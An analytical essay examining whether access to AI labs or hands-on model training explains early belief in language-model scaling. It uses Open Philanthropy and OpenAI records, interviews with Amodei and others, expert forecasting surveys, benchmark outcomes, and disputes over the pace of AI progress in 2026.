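The best-documented link is between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. The annual payment of $10 million equaled about 30% of OpenAI's reported 2017 revenue. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit roughly once a week for all-hands and other meetings.

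Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these ties and said it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations of their kind.

Karnofsky had worked in finance and charity evaluation. He could hear about OpenAI's results before publication without working there as a researcher or having trained a model, so counting everyone not employed by OpenAI as an outsider would misclassify him. But the announcement gives no sign that he heard anything about language models. Its argument was that OpenAI would probably become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's confidence in OpenAI therefore predates GPT-1.

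In an online discussion of the foundation's grants, one participant worried that research resembling ordinary machine learning might fail for reasons that everyone trained in machine learning would miss. Another found that all four technical advisers who assessed MIRI had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment. The foundation didn't seem to have consulted anyone similarly inclined to be critical about the OpenAI grant, and two of the foundation's advisers worked at OpenAI.

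Someone replied that he was pretty critical of deep learning himself but still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. He also doubted that anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. The critic he was replying to named about ten other people who knew it well.

Agreement between advisers is less informative when they share a perspective. Two independent opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, but the combined ratio may be little more than 3 if the advisers formed their view together. The advisers turned out to be right about the importance of deep learning, though a shared blind spot could still affect what they think about aligning it.

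Being close to OpenAI did not make Open Philanthropy's staff expect transformative AI soon. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast with a median date of about 2050. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, she moved the date earlier and said the change came mostly from further thought and talking to people, and less from events in the world. The network explanation predicts that conversations would influence forecasts, but they can pass on good arguments as well as fashionable opinions.

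Musk also kept hearing from OpenAI after he left its board in February 2018. That month Shivon Zilis, who worked for him, asked whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he said yes. In April she reported that a sharp rise in the Dota system's performance was making people there worry that general AI might come sooner than they had thought. On 17 December, two months before the GPT-2 announcement, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to generate short stories the following year.

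Nine days later Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind unless it changed dramatically. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year immediately, so his pessimism was about money, and he may well have accepted the case for scale. But he had heard about OpenAI's work on language in advance and does not seem to have thought it improved OpenAI's prospects much.

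### Remembering having been right

Interviewers want to know how people predicted the success of large language models, so they mostly talk to people who did. If ten researchers had each been certain of a different approach, one of them would now seem far-sighted, and hardly anyone would ask the other nine how they had become so sure.

People who were right early about large language models also made predictions that failed, and these are rarely mentioned. In July 2017 Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By 2020 only the chatbots were close to what he had predicted.

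Anecdotes can make a belief seem older than it was. Amodei says that Sutskever remarked, before OpenAI started, that the models "just want to learn." Sutskever's February 2016 email is compatible with that remark, since a network can be good at learning and still need ideas nobody has had. But someone who knew only the anecdote would probably date Sutskever's belief in scale too early.

People can also remember reaching a belief later than they did. Karpathy has said that he realised only when the GPT-3 paper came out that progress no longer depended mainly on better algorithms. But in January 2018, when he was working for Musk at Tesla, he wrote that he strongly suspected computing power would be necessary for general AI and "possibly even sufficient", and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. In his later account, he may have meant that GPT-3 was the first system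 to show him how to use so much compute. He was also arguing in 2018 that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla for the money, which gave him a reason to emphasise the cost.

Amodei's account shows how much can depend on one uncertain date. He has given interviewers several dates for the steps in his change of mind, including in a conversation with Midha published by the venture capital firm a16z.

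| Interview | What Amodei is dating | Date he gives |
|---|---|---|
| a16z, 2023 | What made him confident that scaling would hold | GPT-2, in 2019 |
| Fridman, 2024 | When language "clicked" as the area to scale up | 2017, on first seeing GPT-1's results |
| Patel, 2026 | When he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" | 2017, when GPT-1 "had just come out" |
| Patel, 2026 | When he first saw the scaling and gave it a 50% chance | 2019 |

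These may all be true. A person can settle on language in 2017 and become confident about how far it will scale two years later. The third row is the problem, because OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. There are at least four ways to read it:

- Amodei wrote the document in 2017, and by "come out" he meant that the results were circulating inside OpenAI. This agrees with what he told Fridman.
- He wrote it in mid-2018, after publication, and misremembers the year.
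- He wrote it in 2017 before he had seen GPT-1 at all, and has since merged two memories.
- He wrote a first version in 2017 and revised it in 2018.

Another detail slightly favours 2017. Amodei told Patel that *The Bitter Lesson*, a similar essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, appeared "a couple years later". Sutton published it in March 2019, less than a year after GPT-1 came out. But Amodei's remark relies on the same memory as the date it supports, so it isn't independent evidence.

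How well lab access explains Amodei's early belief depends on which reading is right. On the first, he had already seen an important unpublished result when he wrote the document. On the second, everyone else could have seen it too. On the third, he formed the hypothesis without GPT-1, which makes his experience with speech and other tasks a better explanation. A dated copy of the document could rule out some of these readings.

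Amodei also has a financial interest in how people remember this history. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and reached $9 or $10 billion in 2025. A company that needs investors to pay for larger models benefits if its founder is known for seeing early that larger models would work. His account may still be accurate, but a document from the time would be stronger evidence than another interview.

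### What the documents from the time show

A federal jury sided with Altman in Musk's case in 2026, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The emails and exhibits from the case are useful here because their writers didn't know how things would turn out.

| Date | Document | On computing power | On language |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Sutskever to Musk | Useful, but less important than ideas | "Doing pretty badly" |
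| July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Essential, with the right algorithms still to find | Expects convincing chatbots within three years |
| January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | OpenAI must build its own chips and a massive data centre | Not part of the route he describes |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | Expects to need "substantial resources" | Not mentioned |
| December 2018 | Altman to Musk | Negotiating a move to Microsoft's computers | Fast progress, with a good dialogue bot hoped for in 2019 |

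OpenAI's leaders were convinced that compute was important by the middle of 2017, a year before the GPT-1 paper. But they expected to use it mainly for self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with each other. Sutskever thought such agents would always face a challenge at their own level and so could get smarter without limit. In January 2018 Brockman called self-play a "credible path" and cited Dota and AlphaGo as proof.

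In July 2017, Sutskever also still thought several key ideas were missing, including how to make a system curious and how to get it to use what it had learned about one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm after two to four years of experiments in a simulated world full of competing agents. So he did not yet fully hold the scaling hypothesis, and he was pursuing general AI through a different approach from the one that later produced most of OpenAI's progress.

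The trial exhibits are consistent with this. OpenAI's 2017 tax return, as summarised by The Verge, mentions scaling up reinforcement learning to beat the best human players at a restricted version of Dota 2. Altman's December 2018 update mentions language after Dota and the robot hand. By October 2020 he was telling Musk that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars to compete with DeepMind, and describing GPT-3 as the most powerful language model in existence.

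OpenAI's Charter says little about technical beliefs, but it is relevant to access. Ten months before OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, it wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. The public could therefore expect a wider gap between what OpenAI knew and what it published.

These documents have their own biases. Lawyers and OpenAI chose which ones to release, some passages are blacked out, and several of the emails were meant to win or keep a donor's support. Nearly all the emails come from founders, funders and their staff. Radford, who built GPT-1, wrote none of them, so the archive may not include the views of the researchers who expected the most from text.

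## Whether AI company employees now forecast progress differently or better

If access to a lab's results or experience training models still shapes what people expect, AI company employees as a group should make different forecasts of AI progress from other experts. Surveys of hundreds of people can show whether they do, which the careers of a few well-known people can't. Employees might expect faster progress and be wrong, so their accuracy is a separate question, with much less evidence.

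### Forecasts by profession

In June 2025, forecasting researchers began a monthly survey of people whom policymakers might consult about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first three rounds. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also had 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

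Most of the questions, such as how many American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, will have checkable answers. Participants are paid partly for accuracy, which gives them some reason to say what they believe.

Experts in the four professions gave much the same forecasts. In 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. A few of the 32 may be real differences, but no profession consistently expected faster progress than the others.

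The survey was able to detect large differences, such as the one between the median expert, who expected AI to assist 18% of work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public, who expected 10%. But it could have missed a moderate tendency for industry employees to forecast faster progress than computer scientists. With two groups of 76 people, a survey has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. If the gap were that size, a randomly chosen industry employee would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen computer scientist about 63% of the time.

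### Who counts as industry

A bigger problem is that "industry" covers people with very different access. Only 20 of the 76 industry employees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Another 21 had worked on a leading language model or were employed by another large or well-funded AI company. The remaining 35 joined the group in other ways, such as through recommendations from other participants.

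This mixture could hide a large difference. Suppose the 20 people at the five leading companies gave rapid progress a 40% chance on average, and the other 56 gave it 20%. The industry average would be

$$\frac{20 \times 40 + 56 \times 20}{76} \approx 25\%$$

so a gap of 20 points between the leading companies and everyone else would look like a gap of 5. Even at those five companies, an employee may never see an unreleased model.

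Employees of the top AI labs were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave lab employees' answers extra weight to correct for this, and the overall results hardly changed. But weighting can't account for differences in views between the lab employees who responded and those who didn't, and those with the most striking private information may well have been the least willing to take part.

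### Probabilities for 2030

For a second survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) set out to recruit staff from the organisations behind frontier models, the most capable models of the day. They asked respondents to divide their probability between three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
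- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days.

The table gives each group's average probabilities. The last column shows the range that contains the middle half of the answers about rapid progress.

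| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy staff | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 5–20% |
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 6.7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% |

The average probabilities that AI specialists and economists gave rapid progress differ by only about two percentage points, while the middle half of the specialists' answers spans 15 points. For slow progress, the two averages are half a point apart, and the middle half of the specialists' answers runs from 16.5% to 60%. Profession therefore predicts very little about how fast someone expects AI to improve. The public, with hardly any lab access or machine learning experience, gave rapid progress the highest probability of any group, so a high probability is not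 a sign of inside knowledge.

The table combines 27 industry employees with 25 policy researchers. If the policy researchers gave rapid progress a 14% chance, as the economists did, the industry average would be about 18%. If they gave it only 10%, the industry average would be nearly 22%. Industry employees may therefore have thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but the combined figure makes it unlikely that most of them shared their chief executives' expectations.

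It is also hard to know how typical these 27 people were. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to people in the AI industry, counting duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. It paid $100 an hour but took eight hours on average, so researchers busy training frontier models were probably less likely to complete it.

### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

In February 2026 the monthly panel answered a shorter version of the same survey. This time the results list computer scientists separately, many of whom are professors with years of practical experience. The table gives each group's median answers. "Growth" means annual US GDP growth if progress is rapid.

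| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy staff | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| General public | 20% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did. If hands-on experience led people to expect faster progress, the reverse should be true. But the computer scientists expected rapid progress to increase economic growth by much more than the economists did. Technical people and economists seem to disagree more about how AI would affect the economy than about what it will be able to do, and training neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on those economic effects.

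Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by breaking down the variance, a measure of spread, in each group's forecasts. In the AI specialists' forecasts of growth around 2030, about 85% of the variance came from individuals' uncertainty about their own answers, about 14% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.5% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

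That last figure probably understates how much people disagree about AI itself. Two people can both choose the rapid scenario while one imagines AI as capable as an excellent office worker and the other imagines AI far beyond any human scientist. They would then give different growth forecasts, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect was limited, because the written explanations suggested that people understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

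All the expert groups gave rapid progress a higher probability in the February panel than in the longer survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists' median rose from 10% to 20%, and the AI specialists' from 15% to 23%. The samples differed, so some of the increase may come from who took part. It could also be an ordinary reaction to new public models, and the economists moved at least as much as the people closer to the technology.

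### What was wrong with the scenarios

The scenario question asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Critics found that the panel's organisers had made a serious error in 2025 by reporting the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

The probability of rapid progress is different from the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will recognise it might answer 60%, their probability, or 100%, the most likely share of the vote. The organisers later corrected their report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

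Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no option for less progress. One of its designers replied that participants only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The rapid end of the scale matters more than the slow end for comparing insiders with outsiders. Someone who expects AI to do a little better than the best human researchers in 2030 has to choose the rapid scenario, and so does someone who expects it to transform the world by 2028. If lab employees differ from other experts mainly in how seriously they take the most extreme outcomes, this question can't measure the difference.

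### The gap between the experts and the lab leaders

Murphy and colleagues noted that in 2025 the leaders of the best-known AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel rejected such early dates.

The panel gave its own dates in a later round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. If that happened, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

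Some of the gap is explained by the definition, which required the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A chief executive who talks about human-level AI may mean something less demanding.

Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked it.) If the review is right, neither access nor experience is enough to determine what somebody believes.

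AI company leaders are a poor sample of their own employees. There are only a few of them, some founded companies because they already expected AI to improve quickly, and they have a financial reason to predict that it will. The surveys suggest that the ordinary AI industry employee's forecasts are closer to an economist's than to Dario Amodei's, although too few lab staff took part to be sure.

Opinion outside the labs has been moving toward the leaders' views. The panel has twice rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by more than half. Most superforecasters presumably had little lab access or practical experience, so public evidence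 seems to have been bringing them closer to the experts.

### Who has been more accurate

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several tests. They expected 57% by June 2022 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, but the best score was 68%. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%.

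Lab access would have helped with the MMLU question. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60%, but DeepMind didn't publish the model until December 2021. Anyone at DeepMind who knew that score during the contest would have known that a forecast of 57% was too low, but they would have lost this advantage once Gopher was published.

Hands-on experience didn't help Steinhardt much in predicting progress on the MATH benchmark. Though he specializes in machine learning, he was surprised that forecasters expected a score of 52% by 2025, which seemed very high when the best models were scoring about 7%. Even that forecast was too cautious, since Google's Minerva nearly reached 52% three years early.

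In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI did reach that standard, so the experts had assigned nearly four times as much probability to the correct outcome. Both groups still thought it very unlikely, and the experts' figure was close to the one Christiano gave in his argument with Yudkowsky. This is modest evidence that knowing the field helps, but not all the experts were lab employees, so it is weak evidence about the effect of lab access.

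Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, meaning whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The new panel should eventually help, because its members answer both short-term and long-term questions and its organisers can score them by profession.

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon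 of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The median expert also expected it to take until 2030 for a model to reach eight hours at that success rate. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so even at one doubling a year, a model would get there in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters said 2028, which was closer to the trend than the experts' forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't give separate figures on this question for industry employees, who may have done better than the other experts.

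In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. Lab leaders had forecast this kind of progress more accurately than the median expert, whatever their reasons for expecting it.

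### What lab leaders predicted

Their forecasts outside mathematics have a more mixed record. Some of the best-known predictions have reached their dates, while others remain open.

| Person and date | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | Within two or three years, an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | Largely right |
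| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong on any broad definition |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | General AI probably during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
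| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Open until 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Something like general AI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly sooner within that range | Open until the 2030s |

Amodei's prediction about code is the most informative of the failed forecasts. Judging by Leike's account of his team, Amodei was nearly right about his own company, but he overestimated how quickly everyone else would change how they worked. Lab access may even have contributed to the mistake, because Anthropic's staff had the newest models, knew how to use them and had strong reasons to do so.

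Lab leaders have tended to predict language models better than the physical world or other people's institutions. Sutskever's 2017 predictions, for example, were right about chatbots but wrong about robotics. Unemployment depends on all three, which is a good reason to give lab leaders' views on it less weight than their views on the next model. For comparison, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected American unemployment of about 5% in 2030, or 6% if progress was rapid.

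A list like this is hard to score fairly. Several of the predictions are only that something "could" happen, and journalists repeat the boldest ones. An event that a leader gives a 30% chance should usually not happen, but few leaders attach a probability to their predictions.

### Using AI does not guarantee good judgment about it

Many more people have now used language models than have trained them. METR tested how well experience using them helps people judge AI's effects on their own work. In its trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

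Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer than they would have without it.

METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected a time saving of 39% and machine learning experts expected 38%. Both groups were badly wrong, and expertise in machine learning made almost no difference to the forecasts.

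A study of sixteen people using the tools of early 2025 can't show how AI affects programmers now. METR's follow-up, in February 2026, estimated that returning participants took about 18% less time with newer AI tools and new recruits about 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. By then, many programmers didn't want to do certain tasks without AI, even for pay, so they kept those tasks out of the experiment. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks, so the true time saving may have been larger.

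The first trial is still relevant to how much weight to give lab employees' impressions. Some of METR's participants had used earlier tools every day for months, and they were sincere but wrong about whether AI was helping them at all. An employee who says that a new model has doubled their speed could be making the same mistake, even after months of daily use. Training models is a different skill from using them, but it doesn't obviously prevent this error.

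### The dispute over the pace of progress in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei claimed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress was becoming drastically faster and that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build better successors. But Anthropic's own measurements had shown no sustained doubling of the pace. The writer Ramez Naam also reviewed the labs' data that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat.

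Amodei and his critics may disagree less than it seems. A lab that now takes eight months to make the progress that used to take twelve is moving 1.5 times as fast. Its staff would find that drastic, but someone looking for a doubling would correctly report that there hadn't been one. Amodei could also be right about where things are heading before the measurements show it, as he was when GPT-2 translated badly. But he could use the same reasoning to keep his claim after almost any disappointing result.

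Lab access matters more in this dispute than it did in arguments about GPT-3, because outsiders could eventually try GPT-3 themselves but can't watch a lab's researchers at work. Sarma and colleagues argue that labs are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They want labs to adopt standard measurements that the labs could share if necessary.

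Naam could use only what the labs had published, so unpublished results might prove him wrong. That possibility does little to defend Amodei's view against Anthropic's measurements, because Anthropic employees made them and could see far more of the company's research than Naam could.
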